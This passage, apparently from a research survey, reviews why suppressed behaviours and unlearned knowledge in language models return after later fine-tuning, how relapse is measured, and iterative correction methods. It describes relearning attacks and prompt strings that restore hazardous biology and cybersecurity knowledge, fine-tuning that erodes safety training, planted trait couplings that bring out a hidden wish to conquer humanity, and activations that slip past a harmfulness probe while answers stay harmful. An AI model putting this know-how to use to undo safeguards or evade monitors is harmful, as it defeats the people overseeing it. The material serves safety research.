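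Training would reach these values if it ran for long enough, but it moves slowly along flat directions. Suppose each step moves a weight by 0.1 times the gradient. After 20 steps, the weight in the steep example has moved by 0.88 out of 1, while the weight in the flat example has moved by only 0.02 out of 10. After 1,000 steps, the second weight has still moved by less than 1. Optimisers that enlarge small gradients, such as Adam, reduce this difference. Even so, low curvature probably doesn't explain why some celebrities return within 20 steps.

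A more basic difficulty is that the linear model assumes complete erasure. Nothing of the old concept remains along the forgotten direction, so any later change in the weight there comes from the new images and noise. A model that had never seen the concept would also start at *w* = 0 and would change in the same way. The analysis shows how training on other images can move the weight away from zero, but not how a particular face could return without pictures of it. It also cannot explain why UCE is more durable, because it treats every complete erasure alike. Suriyakumar and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results extend to nonlinear models.

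Results outside this model also support the idea that overlap matters. Overlapping gradients should produce the reversal along the line of erasure seen in small networks. *When Forgotten Facts Return* uses a linear approximation around the current weights to derive a formula for how knowledge-graph embeddings respond to later fine-tuning. Such a formula can indicate which forgotten facts are at risk before training starts.

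*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that fine-tuning a model only in directions at right angles to those its safety depends on doesn't protect that safety for long. The first updates may avoid the sensitive directions, but the curvature of the new task's error gradually bends the path of training towards them. According to the paper's main theorem, the damage to safety grows with the fourth power of training time. A steady sideways acceleration gives a drift proportional to the square of time, and if damage grows with the square of the drift, it is proportional to the fourth power of time. Twice as much training would then do 16 times the damage, as long as the approximation holds. Because the damage starts so slowly, a short test could easily miss it.

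### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, attribute the return of unwanted behaviours to the amount of data used to train each behaviour. Pretraining uses far more data than correction does, and they argue that further training therefore tends to move the model back towards what it learned in pretraining. They call this property elasticity.

In this argument, a language model is a tool for compressing text. An ideal code uses −log₂ *p* bits for a text to which the model gives probability *p*, so a text with probability 1/8 takes three bits. Training a model to predict its data better is the same as training it to compress the data into fewer bits. Because a model has limited capacity, it should use most of that capacity on the largest dataset to keep the total number of bits small.

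Suppose a model has learned from a large pretraining set *D*₁ and a much smaller alignment set *D*₂, and is then trained on a little new data. Ji and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that the model's compression of the alignment set changes about |*D*₁| / |*D*₂| times as fast as its compression of the pretraining set. If the pretraining set is 10,000 times as large, compression of the alignment set changes about 10,000 times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end. When the pair is pulled, the stiff spring hardly stretches and the weak one does nearly all the stretching.

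The proof assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together. In practice, developers fine-tune on the new data alone, so nothing in the training directly rewards the model for compressing the pretraining data well. The theorem also assumes a particular pattern in how often different texts occur, which the researchers list as their main theoretical limitation. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether real models behave this way.

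Ji and colleagues tested resistance, the idea that a model is harder to move away from its pretrained state than back towards it. They fine-tuned a model and saved it at three points. They trained an earlier version on a later version's answers, and the later version on the earlier one's. Training the later version on the earlier one's answers gave the lower training error in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some gaps were large, such as 0.167 against 0.235, but one was only 0.1719 against 0.1721. The error also depends on how predictable the answers are, so the earlier versions may have written text that is easier to imitate.

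The other experiment tested for rebound, in which a more thoroughly corrected model falls back faster. The researchers trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive examples, either safe answers or favourable film reviews, and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training started better but ended worse. Their scores fell quickly and then levelled off, which fits the idea that they were returning to a resting point. Rebound was also stronger in larger models and those with more pretraining. But the negative examples taught the unwanted behaviour directly, so the experiment is a poor test of whether a model drifts back by itself.

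In a cleaner test, Huang, Chen and Dong used four datasets of increasing variety, from a single fixed refusal to answers in ten different styles, to teach models to refuse harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. The models still became less safe, and this happened faster in those that had learned from less varied refusals.

Their mathematics suggests a reason that doesn't involve the pretraining data. They split the effect of a training step into a driving term, which depends on the new data, and a rebound term, which depends on the model's current answers. In the simplest case, with one-token answers, the rebound term is

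−*aA* + (1 − *a*)*B*.

Here *a* is the probability of a safe answer. *A* measures how concentrated the safe answers are. It is 1 if the model always uses the same refusal and 0.1 if it uses ten refusals equally often. *B* is the same measure for unsafe answers. With *a* = 0.9 and *B* = 0.1, the term is −0.89 for a single refusal and −0.08 for ten, so a model that has learned one stock refusal loses its safety much faster. The same formula implies that misaligned models are unstable too. When the researchers fine-tuned models on harmful advice and then on good advice, most of the misalignment disappeared within a few steps.

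This formula has no term for pretraining. The rebound term pushes a model away from its current answers, and whether that takes it back to its pretrained state depends on the new data. Models that have apparently returned also keep traces of their correction. Huang, Chen and Dong trained Gemma-2-2B on safe answers and then on unsafe ones until its safety score was back at the original level. In one run, the average log-probability of a token in the safe answers was −1.376 for the original model, −1.152 for a model with 128 steps of earlier safety training and −1.041 for one with 1,024 steps. Tokens in the safe answers were therefore about 40% more likely on average under the 1,024-step model than under the original. Some of this increase could come from the unsafe training, which used the same kinds of prompt, but the steady rise with the amount of safety training suggests that some effect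 of the safety training survived.

Models with more of this earlier training also relearned the behaviour faster. The effect also holds for unwanted behaviour. A model that had been misaligned and then corrected became misaligned again after only a few steps of bad training. A surviving trace of the misalignment explains this, whereas a pull towards pretraining doesn't, because the misalignment came from fine-tuning.

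*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extends elasticity to single training examples. It suggests that the examples with the largest gradients, which the aligned model predicts worst, do most to return the model to its pretrained state. From 15,000 harmless instructions and answers, the researchers selected 3,000 with large gradients, 3,000 with medium gradients and 3,000 at random. Qwen-2.5-7B's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 2.1% to 18.4% after training on the large-gradient examples, to 12.7% after the random ones and to 5.8% after the medium-gradient ones. The large-gradient examples also left the model's predictions closer to those of the pretrained model, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the medium-gradient ones.

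Large gradients move a model further in any direction, so this alone doesn't show a pull towards pretraining. To separate the two effects, Bach and colleagues capped the size of the gradients. In a longer run of four tasks, this reduced harmful compliance only from 36.7% to 31.2%, whereas choosing middling examples reduced it to 10.2%, so the content of the examples evidently matters. Their direct test of direction was less conclusive. Large-gradient examples pointed slightly more towards the pretrained weights in the last layer, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.41, but not in the middle layers.

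Many of the large-gradient examples had very short answers, whereas aligned models usually give long ones. The examples may therefore cause damage by changing the style of the answer, including its opening. If so, this result would be as much a case of shallow change as of elasticity.

### Coupling

Training can also restore a behaviour because the model has learned to associate it with another one. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) call two behaviours coupled when fine-tuning a model on one also brings out the other. The emergent misalignment that fine-tuning on insecure code can cause is an unplanned example. In October 2026, the researchers showed how to create couplings deliberately.

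The researchers first trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B on 1,000 documents about an invented character with two traits, mixed with ordinary web text. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Another, Quanquer, is interested in quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity. After training on the documents alone, the models showed neither trait in their answers. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the harmless trait. The other trait appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to questions designed to reveal it. Models fine-tuned the same way without first training on the documents never showed it.

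The effect depended on fine-tuning with the matching trait. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on a similar but different trait, such as an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics, produced the unwanted trait in at most 10% of answers, compared with 49% to 93% after the matching fine-tuning. Links could also form chains. When some documents paired the duck style with discouraging friendships, and others paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky, training on the duck style alone led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of answers, even though no document had mentioned the duck style and whisky together.

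Prompting can trigger the same link without any further fine-tuning. When Hahm and colleagues told the models to show the harmless trait, the unwanted one appeared in 45% to 56% of answers. Adding the harmless trait's typical activations also brought out the unwanted trait, even after they subtracted the part that the two traits had in common. This overlap therefore can't fully explain the link.

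The researchers came closest to testing recurrence when they tried to unlearn the unwanted trait in advance. They used negative preference optimisation on 1,000 examples of it, then fine-tuned on the harmless trait as before. The harmless trait appeared as usual, but the unwanted one appeared in none of the answers for any of the three characters. This shows that a removed trait can stay absent after later training on a linked one. However, the developer has to know about the link beforehand, and the researchers present the result only as a proof of principle.

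In these experiments the unwanted trait had not appeared before the harmless fine-tuning, so they show a hidden behaviour emerging rather than a removed one returning. The documents also made the link between traits unusually explicit. For a character that likes owls and acacia trees, the instructions for writing the documents stated that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. This may explain some of the selectivity. Ordinary training data rarely states such rules, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether similar links form in realistic pretraining.

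Removing behaviours together might itself link them. The five cybersecurity examples that Dang and colleagues used may have restored biology because the same training had suppressed both subjects. Developers could anticipate this kind of link more easily, because they know which behaviours they removed together.

### Which explanations compete?

Shallow change is one way a removal can leave the machinery intact. If training alters only the first few tokens of an answer, most of what produces the old answer remains. Geometry can then describe how later training undoes the change, and coupling can describe why some harmless data undoes it when similar data doesn't.

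If the machinery behind a behaviour stays intact after correction, that conflicts with one reading of the linear diffusion model, in which the behaviour can return even after complete erasure. Given the same data, a corrected model should acquire the behaviour faster than a model that never had it if something survived, and just as quickly if erasure was complete. The traces that Huang, Chen and Dong found suggest that something survives, at least in language models.

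Elasticity is weakest as an explanation for the return of behaviours that a model learned after pretraining. The authors in the TOFU benchmark are invented, so a pull towards pretraining should make a model forget them. Yet fine-tuning on questions about other authors brought back names that had been removed. Only a looser version of elasticity could explain this, in which a model returns to whatever it learned from more data, at any stage of training. Elasticity remains a plausible explanation for the loss of safety training, since pretraining data contains plenty of harmful text.

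One experiment could test all five explanations, using a model small enough to train from scratch many times. Some copies would learn an unwanted behaviour during pretraining, others would learn it during brief fine-tuning, and a control group would never learn it. The researchers would remove the behaviour from the first two groups by several methods, check that all copies passed the same tests, and then train every copy further on the same sets of new data. These sets would differ in how closely they resembled the behaviour and whether they included something linked to it.

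| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Intact machinery | Corrected copies regain the behaviour faster than the control group learns it |
| Shallow change | Removals that affect later tokens last longer than equally successful removals that affect only the opening |
| Geometry | Gradient overlap, measured before the further training, predicts how much of the behaviour returns |
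| Elasticity | Ordinary text restores the behaviour only in copies that learned it during pretraining |
| Coupling | Examples of a linked behaviour restore it, but similar examples of an unlinked one don't |

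## How is recurrence measured?

Most of these explanations predict how quickly or how completely a behaviour returns, so testing them requires a measure that works across models and behaviours. Raw rates are a poor choice because they don't account for how common the behaviour was before removal. A rise from 10% to 25% undoes most of the reduction if the behaviour originally appeared in 30% of answers, but only a small part of it if the behaviour appeared in 90%.

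The relapse share allows for this by dividing the rise by the improvement that the removal made:

relapse share = (rate after later training − rate just after removal) / (original rate − rate just after removal)

Suppose removal reduces a behaviour from 60% of answers to 10%, and later training raises it to 25%. The later training reversed 15 of the 50 points removed, so the relapse share is 15/50 = 0.30. The share is 0 if the behaviour stays at its reduced rate and 1 if it returns to its original rate. The share is unreliable when the removal had little effect. After a reduction from 60% to 57%, a rise of three points gives a share of 1, although chance alone could cause a rise that small.

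### Subtracting the untreated model's rise

Later training can also make a behaviour more common in a model that never underwent the removal. Researchers can check for this by giving the original model the same training. If its rate rises from 60% to 70%, then 10 of the 15 points in the example would probably have appeared anyway. That leaves an excess of five points, so the corrected relapse share is 5/50 = 0.10.

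*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) shows how much this correction can matter. A language model that reads "I believe the answer is B" often switches to B, even though the remark is not evidence for B. Consistency training teaches the model to answer the same way with and without such a cue. The researchers compared four versions, which match the model's written answers (BCT), its activations (ACT), the parts of the text it attends to (AttCT), or how often it picks the suggested option (RMCT) across the two prompts. They then fine-tuned the corrected models and the originals for 125 steps on 2,000 ordinary instructions. The rates below are the percentage of questions on which a wrong cue makes a model follow the suggestion, counting only questions it answers correctly without a cue.

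| Model and method | Before later training | After later training | Relapse share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, original | 49.0 | 58.9 | | |
| BCT | 11.6 | 18.5 | 0.187 | −0.079 |
| ACT | 24.1 | 33.0 | 0.355 | −0.044 |
| AttCT | 25.7 | 36.3 | 0.452 | 0.026 |
| RMCT | 9.1 | 19.9 | 0.269 | 0.020 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 55.5 | 69.9 | | |
| BCT | 35.0 | 49.2 | 0.666 | −0.071 |
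| ACT | 23.6 | 43.4 | 0.619 | 0.162 |
| AttCT | 27.4 | 42.7 | 0.543 | 0.026 |
| RMCT | 4.2 | 19.2 | 0.294 | 0.012 |

The original Gemma's cue-following rate rose by almost 10 points after fine-tuning. When that rise is subtracted, the loss for every Gemma method is within noise of zero. Without the subtraction, the methods seem to lose between 19% and 45% of their gains. The fine-tuning evidently made Gemma follow cues more in general, and there is little sign that it specifically undid the consistency training.

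ACT on Llama is a possible exception. Its corrected share was positive in all three training runs, with a mean of 0.162, but the 95% interval is −0.021 to 0.346. Three runs are too few to tell whether ACT relapsed.

Subtracting percentage points also assumes that the same training adds the same number of points to every model, which is doubtful for a model that starts near zero. Another way to compare the rises is by the odds, the chance that a model follows the cue divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds rose almost sixfold for RMCT on Llama and less than doubled for the original model. By this measure RMCT relapsed more than ACT, although its corrected share is only 0.012. A low corrected share is therefore weak evidence of durability when removal has pushed the rate close to zero. A developer who wants to know how often users will meet the behaviour needs the uncorrected rate in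 any case.

### How much later training, and on what data?

A relapse share applies only to the kind and amount of later training that produced it. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) limits this training to as many examples as the forget set contains. Training on examples from the forget set restored performance faster than training on related or unrelated data, so it gives a worst case. Recovery can peak partway through training, as it did in Yoon and colleagues' experiments, so a single measurement at the end may miss the peak.

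The choice of data can favour one method over another. Gupta and colleagues took the instructions for later training from the same file as some of BCT's training data, though they used different examples. The test may therefore have been easier for BCT than for the other methods. They also froze the LoRA adapter that held each correction and trained a new one beside it. The later training could counteract the correction but not overwrite it, so the result might differ for a developer who keeps training the corrected weights.

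### Which prompts, and how many answers?

The measured improvement and relapse both depend on the test prompts, so some test prompts should differ from those used in the correction. Gupta and colleagues put every training cue before the question. On Gemma, ACT removed 92% of cue following when the cue came before the question, but only 9% when it came at the end of the prompt. Testing new questions with the cue still before the question would have missed this difference.

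They also tested five types of cue that the training had left out, such as an earlier answer planted in the conversation. On these cues, ACT and AttCT lost all of their improvement on Gemma. After subtracting the original model's rise, ACT had still lost 42% of its improvement and AttCT 50%. Both methods had improved little on these cues in the first place, which inflates the percentages. The figures also don't include a later correction to the scoring of two cue types. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a removal that lasts on the trained cue will last on others.

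Many tests take one answer per prompt and have the model choose its most probable token each time, which can hide a behaviour completely. If a model has a 45% chance of giving the suggested answer and a 55% chance of giving the right one, the test records no cue following. Sampling several answers would reveal it, but the result depends on how the answers are combined. If a behaviour has a 20% chance of appearing in each of three answers, it will appear at least once 49% of the time, but in a majority only 10% of the time. The average over all the answers estimates the 20% itself, which is the figure needed to calculate a relapse share.

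Repeating the training also matters, because results can vary widely between runs. For BCT on Llama, the corrected share had a standard deviation of 0.362 across three runs, so its mean of −0.071 is almost meaningless.

The way answers are read can also create a false relapse. Gupta and colleagues at first inferred each answer from the probabilities of the first token. For Llama after BCT, this disagreed with the model's written answer on 19.7% of prompts and produced an apparent rise in cue following on the untrained cues. The method also failed on Gemma after the benign fine-tuning, so they measured relapse from the written answers. Later training can change how a model phrases its answers, and if the scoring method depends on phrasing, this change may be wrongly counted as a return of the behaviour.

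### When the test teaches the answer

A relearning test can raise a model's score by teaching it something new, even when researchers try to keep the answers out of the relearning data. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors, then tested it on other questions from the same collection. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU, so it had no knowledge of these authors to recover. Its accuracy still rose significantly, apparently because the questions contain patterns that help a model guess. In an unlearned model, the same rise would have looked like recovered knowledge.

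Feng and colleagues argue that prompts can add information too. Their example is Łucki and colleagues' attack, which searches for a 100-token string to put before each question. The string raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% on just under 1,300 biology questions. Picking one of four options takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, so the correct answers amount to about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits, which is enough to encode all the correct answers.

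The string has room for the answers but may not contain them, especially as the search used fewer than ten questions. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct until it had memorised the test, and used that copy to search for a string. When they gave the string to the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. A prompt can thus raise the score of a model that never unlearned anything. But the string may have made the model better at multiple-choice questions in general, without passing on any biology. Another of their results suggests this, because accuracy on the biology test with an attack string was 53.9% when they looked at which letter the model favoured, but 26.3% when it had to write out the answer.

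Format also affected the fine-tuning tests, where models tended to relearn from fewer examples when the new data had the same format as the unlearning data. Another test measured how short a prompt could be and still get the model to write the correct biology answer. Success was less common than in the original model after representation misdirection, but more common after NPO. When the model only had to choose a letter, success was slightly less common after both methods. Testing in only one format could therefore produce the wrong ranking of methods.

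Feng and colleagues propose two principles for testing. The first, "minimal information injection", is that a test should add as little information to the model as possible, and that researchers should set and report a limit on how much it may add. The second, "downstream task awareness", is that researchers should test the model in the ways people will use it. For this, they recommend a table showing how much forgotten information the model outputs in each format.

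### Comparing with a model that never learned it

The stricter control in relearning experiments is a model trained without the forget set, which can show how much of the behaviour a model learns from the test's training alone. If that training raises the rate of the behaviour from 10% to 20% in the control and from 10% to 25% in the unlearned model, only the extra five points suggest that something survived the removal. Giving the original model the same training tests instead whether the training makes the behaviour more common in a model that already has it.

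In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) test the measures themselves. They trained 30 small models on a set of TOFU facts and 30 on similar data without those facts, then checked how well 12 measures could tell the two groups apart. ROUGE, one of the 12, scores how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference answer. When one model is picked at random from each group, the model trained on the facts gets the higher ROUGE score 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

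ROUGE did worse when Dorna and colleagues retrained unlearned models on the forget set. If a measure correctly shows that the facts are gone, its score should rise no faster during retraining than it does for a control model that never learned them. ROUGE scored only 0.48 for robustness because many unlearned models relearned the facts faster than the control learned them, so a model can score low on ROUGE straight after unlearning and still retain the knowledge. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) extends these checks to measures for models that work with both images and text.

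### Resistance or collapse?

A model can also have a relapse share near zero because it no longer produces anything useful. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that, after excessive unlearning, ignore the whole prompt and write nonsense, such as a row of dots.

Xu and colleagues guard against this by checking whether performance on retained data collapsed, as well as whether the forgotten performance came back. The ideal is a removal that later training can't reverse and that leaves everything else intact. They found this extremely hard to achieve and identified one case that seemed to qualify.

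*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* uses a measure of change inside the model. For each weight *θᵢ*, it calculates the sensitivity

*Fᵢ* = average of (∂*L*/∂*θᵢ*)²,

where *L* is the model's error on a text. A high value means that small changes to the weight have a large effect on the error. The next step is to compare the full list of sensitivities before unlearning, *F*, with the list afterwards, *F*′, using the relative change ‖*F* − *F*′‖ / ‖*F*‖. TRIAGE does this for the forget set, for closely related material that the model should keep, and for general text from Wikipedia. A well-targeted removal should change the sensitivities most on the forget set.

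The table shows how the same relearning attack affected 11 models, each made from Llama-3.1-8B with a different unlearning method. The last column gives the accuracy they regained on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions.

| Effect of unlearning on sensitivities | Methods | Change on general text | Accuracy regained (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 3 | Below 1% | −0.2 to 0.6 |
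| Large on the forget set, small on general text | 5 | 0.2% to 2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Large on general text | 3 | 11.4% to 15.3% | 0.0 to 1.2 |

Neither the methods that changed almost nothing nor those that damaged the model's handling of general text achieved a lasting removal, but the two groups would look equally durable if judged by regained accuracy alone. The methods with almost no effect left the knowledge in place, so there was nothing to regain, while the most destructive ones removed the model's general abilities along with the knowledge.

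Regained accuracy is also misleading for the five methods in between, because it depends on how much accuracy each method had removed. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the forget set by 55.1%, to the 25% expected from guessing, so the original model must have scored about 56%. Representation misdirection reduced accuracy by 48.4%, or about 27 points, and the attack restored 27.4 points, so its relapse share was about 1. Direct preference optimisation had removed only about five points, so there was little for the attack to restore.

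These results show that TRIAGE can distinguish collapse from resistance. The experiment doesn't seem to have included a durable removal, so it doesn't show that TRIAGE can identify one. A large change in sensitivity may also reflect suppression. The pattern depends on the model as well as the method. Representation misdirection had a clear effect on Llama-3.1-8B but almost none on Qwen3-32B.

### Does the earlier state come back?

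Counting how often an unwanted behaviour occurs doesn't show what has replaced it. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) test whether unlearning returns a model to its earlier, correct state. Llama-3 8B correctly answered 65.8% of 1,051 questions about 50 famous people. They then trained it on passages containing false facts, for example that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. In one version of the experiment, accuracy fell to 45.7%.

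The researchers applied three unlearning methods to the false passages without giving the model the true facts. The divergence method pushes the model's predictions on those passages away from the ones it made before unlearning. The table covers questions that the model had answered correctly before the false training but not after it. A language model judged three sampled answers to each question, and the tested model was counted as correct if at least two were right.

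| Method | Correct answer restored | New wrong answer | False answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73.4% | 20.2% | 6.4% |
| Divergence method | 39.2% | 49.7% | 11.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 21.3% | 66.3% | 12.4% |

If the test had measured only whether the false answer was gone, the methods would have had similar scores of 94%, 89% and 88%. But NPO brought overall accuracy back to 63.4%, while gradient ascent reduced it further, to 35.3%.

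NPO may have succeeded partly because Rezaei and colleagues added the false facts with LoRA, which left the true facts in the original weights. NPO failed after a different kind of corruption. When the researchers replaced common names in Wikipedia passages with the names of five of the famous people, accuracy on those people fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and none of the three methods raised it above 32.4%.

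*RESTOR* doesn't include further training after unlearning, so it can't show whether a restored answer lasts longer than one that has merely changed. Its approach also requires an earlier state worth restoring. One exists for a habit such as ChatGPT's goblins, which a particular reward introduced. A bias learned in pretraining may have no unbiased earlier version, so developers would have to decide what the corrected output should look like before they could measure success.

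## How does repeated correction triggered by inputs work?

After developers decide what the corrected output should look like, they must choose which inputs to correct the model on. They can collect a fixed set of examples and train on it once. In repeated targeted correction, they instead build the training data from the model's current failures and look for new failures after each update.

### The correction loop

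The loop has six steps:

1. Find inputs that elicit the unwanted behaviour, by searching for them or collecting reports from users.
2. Build a corrected target for each input, such as a better answer or a lower probability for certain words.
3. Train the model on these targets. (Some systems instead correct each answer as it appears and leave the weights alone.)
4. Have the updated model answer again, and check the new answers.
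5. Reword or replace inputs that no longer elicit the behaviour, since they have little left to teach.
6. Stop by a rule fixed in advance, such as a rate below 1% on prompts kept out of training.

*Correcting Large Language Model Behavior via Influence Function*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, describes a single-pass correction method called LANCET. It estimates which training examples did most to cause a model's bad outputs, fine-tunes the model using a ranking of those examples, and then stops. All the bad outputs come from the model before correction, so if the corrected model fails in a new way, the data will contain no example of that failure.

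Correcting even a single word can cause new failures. In *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024) set the training target by reducing a flagged token's probability to zero and scaling up the others until they add up to 1. Suppose a model gives three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a reviewer flags the second. The targets for the other two are 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 and 0.2/0.7 = 0.29. If the third word is also offensive but the reviewer missed it, the correction makes it more likely. The researchers acknowledge this risk, and only a new test would reveal it. They also found that training on the model's own outputs changed its other behaviour less than training on text from elsewhere, which is another reason to collect fresh answers. They suggest using their method repeatedly, but their experiments apply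 it only once.

### DAgger

The idea of training a learner on the results of its own mistakes comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced an algorithm for this called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In one test, a program learned to steer a car in a racing game. An expert mostly keeps the car on the road, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back onto it. After one small error, the program can reach situations it never trained on, where it makes further errors.

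DAgger begins by training a program to imitate an expert. The program then drives, and the expert labels each situation it gets into with the right action. The researchers add these examples to the earlier ones, train a new version of the program on the whole collection, and repeat the process. At the end, they keep the version that does best on validation data.

Let *T* be the number of steps in the task, and let *ε* be the chance of a mistake at each step in the situations the expert gets into. If a step can cost at most 1, plain imitation satisfies

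expected cost ≤ expert's cost + *T*²*ε*.

The square arises because there are *T* opportunities for a mistake and each mistake can spoil up to *T* steps. For DAgger, the bound is

expected cost ≤ expert's cost + *uTε* + a constant.

Here *ε* is the error of the best single version on the situations collected over all rounds. The factor *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

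With *T* = 100 and *ε* = 0.001, plain imitation can add as many as 100² × 0.001 = 10 mistakes. If *u* is 1, DAgger's corresponding term is 0.1. Doubling the steps to 200 raises these figures to 40 and 0.2, while DAgger's constant stays the same. Some tasks come fairly close to the quadratic bound. Ross and colleagues cite one in which each output depends on the previous output, and the program trains only with correct previous outputs. For the same *ε*, their formula gives about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 17.7 in 200.

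DAgger's advantage depends on how easily the expert can recover from mistakes. If a single mistake ruins the rest of the task even if the expert then takes over, *u* grows in proportion to *T* and the bound becomes quadratic again. DAgger's *ε* may also be larger, because one program has to do well in a wider range of situations. The proof requires roughly *uT* rounds and a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Neural networks generally don't have such a loss.

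Language models have the same problem as the driving program, because each token a model writes becomes part of its input for the next one. PEARL, the subject of the next section, corrects half-finished bad responses for this reason. But DAgger's guarantee only covers mistakes made while performing a task, not the effects of later training the program on something else.

### Adaptive Unlearning

*LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) applies the loop to models that write code. These models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker who learns an invented name can publish malicious code under it on a public site, where people or AI agents may install it. The researchers' method, Adaptive Unlearning, trains a model on its own answers and needs no human-written examples. They began with 20 prompts for Python code that had each elicited at least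 one real package and one invented one.

To flag the invented names, the researchers have the model write code and then list the packages the code requires. A script looks up each name in a saved copy of PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. The script checks only whether a package exists, so if an attacker has already registered an invented name, the script accepts it and the training makes the model more likely to recommend it.

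The training treats three kinds of token differently. It raises the probability of tokens in real package names and lowers the probability of those in invented names. It also reinforces all the other tokens as the model wrote them, to keep the rest of its behaviour stable. The total loss is

1.00 × *L*(real names) + 1.25 × *L*(invented names) + 1.00 × *L*(other tokens).

The method penalises invented names with the loss from negative preference optimisation, which can be written as log(1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^*β*), where *p* is the current probability, *p*₀ is the original model's and *β* sets the strength. With *β* = 1, the penalty falls from 0.69 to 0.10 as *p* drops from *p*₀ to a tenth of *p*₀. An early version of the method left the other tokens out of the loss, and the model's coding ability got much worse.

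In one example, the model recommended two invented packages, "wsgi" and "asgi", in response to a prompt for a web framework. During training, their probabilities fell towards zero, while the probability of "uvicorn", a real alternative, rose from almost nothing to near certainty.

In each round, the model writes five answers per prompt and trains on them several times before writing new ones. With one training pass per round, the model still invented 13.8% of the package names at the end, compared with 4.0% with 14 passes and 5.7% with 20.

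A prompt counts as exhausted when none of the sampled answers contains an invented package, or after five rounds if that comes first. The model then rewords the prompt, keeping the task and the packages the task needs. It always works from the original prompt so that changes don't build up. The model can reword each prompt up to six times.

An exhausted prompt may still elicit the behaviour. If 20% of the answers to a prompt contain an invented package, there is a 33% chance that five answers contain none (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The five-round limit also retires prompts that are still producing invented names. Some runs ended at a time limit of 12 or 24 hours, and for these the researchers report the checkpoint with the best results. This may make the results look better than they are if the researchers chose the checkpoint using the same prompts they report results for.

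#### Results on held-out prompts

On 40 prompts kept out of training, the share of package names that were invented fell from 21.2% to 2.6% for the DeepSeek-Coder model with 7 billion parameters, and from 27.8% to 6.1% for the one with 16 billion.

They also varied the number of rewordings. The rate on the held-out prompts was 3.9% after six rounds of rewording, against 12.7% (10.7% elsewhere in the paper) after training on the original prompts alone. More rewording didn't help, and with ten rounds the rate rose to 6.3%. Part of the benefit may come from extra training, since each rewording allows up to five more rounds of training.

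ChatGPT wrote the held-out prompts as variants of the training prompts, two for each. The test therefore shows that the correction carries over to new wordings of the same 20 tasks, but it doesn't measure how the models would do on other tasks.

The effect on coding ability differed between the models. The average score on four sets of programming problems rose from 67.0% to 68.6% for the smaller model but fell from 77.4% to 73.2% for the larger one. Spracklen and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that the larger model's score fell because it uses only about 2.4 billion of its parameters for each token, which would give each part of the network a patchier training signal.

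The loop's own contribution is harder to determine. On the smaller model, gradient ascent on a fixed set of answers left 7.2% of names invented. Two reduced versions of Adaptive Unlearning, one that only reinforced real names and one that only suppressed invented ones, each left about 12%. But the full method used a learning rate five times as high as any of these. On the larger model, the suppression-only version had the higher learning rate and reached 7.1%, close to the full method's 6.1%, but it lowered the average coding score to 62.0%.

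Adaptive Unlearning also differs from DAgger because it discards a prompt's old answers when it rewords the prompt. DAgger keeps all its earlier data, which protects earlier corrections. Without such protection, examples forgotten in one round can become recognisable again in a later one. *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal* (2026) calls this side effect forgetting reversal.

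### Generalising to new prompts and surviving later training

A correction generalises if it works on prompts that were not in the training data, and it is durable if it still works after further training changes the model's weights. Spracklen and colleagues tested only generalisation, and didn't fine-tune their corrected models on anything else afterwards. They write that the suppression "persists", meaning that it works without a filter checking every package name.

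*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes an attempt to make a version of Llama 3 8B safe again after the researchers had removed its tendency to refuse harmful requests. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, to recognise harmful answers. In each round, the model wrote new answers, training pushed their activations towards the harmless side of the probe's boundary, and the researchers updated the probe to fit the changed model. When they left the probe fixed instead, the activations crossed the boundary but many of the answers remained harmful.

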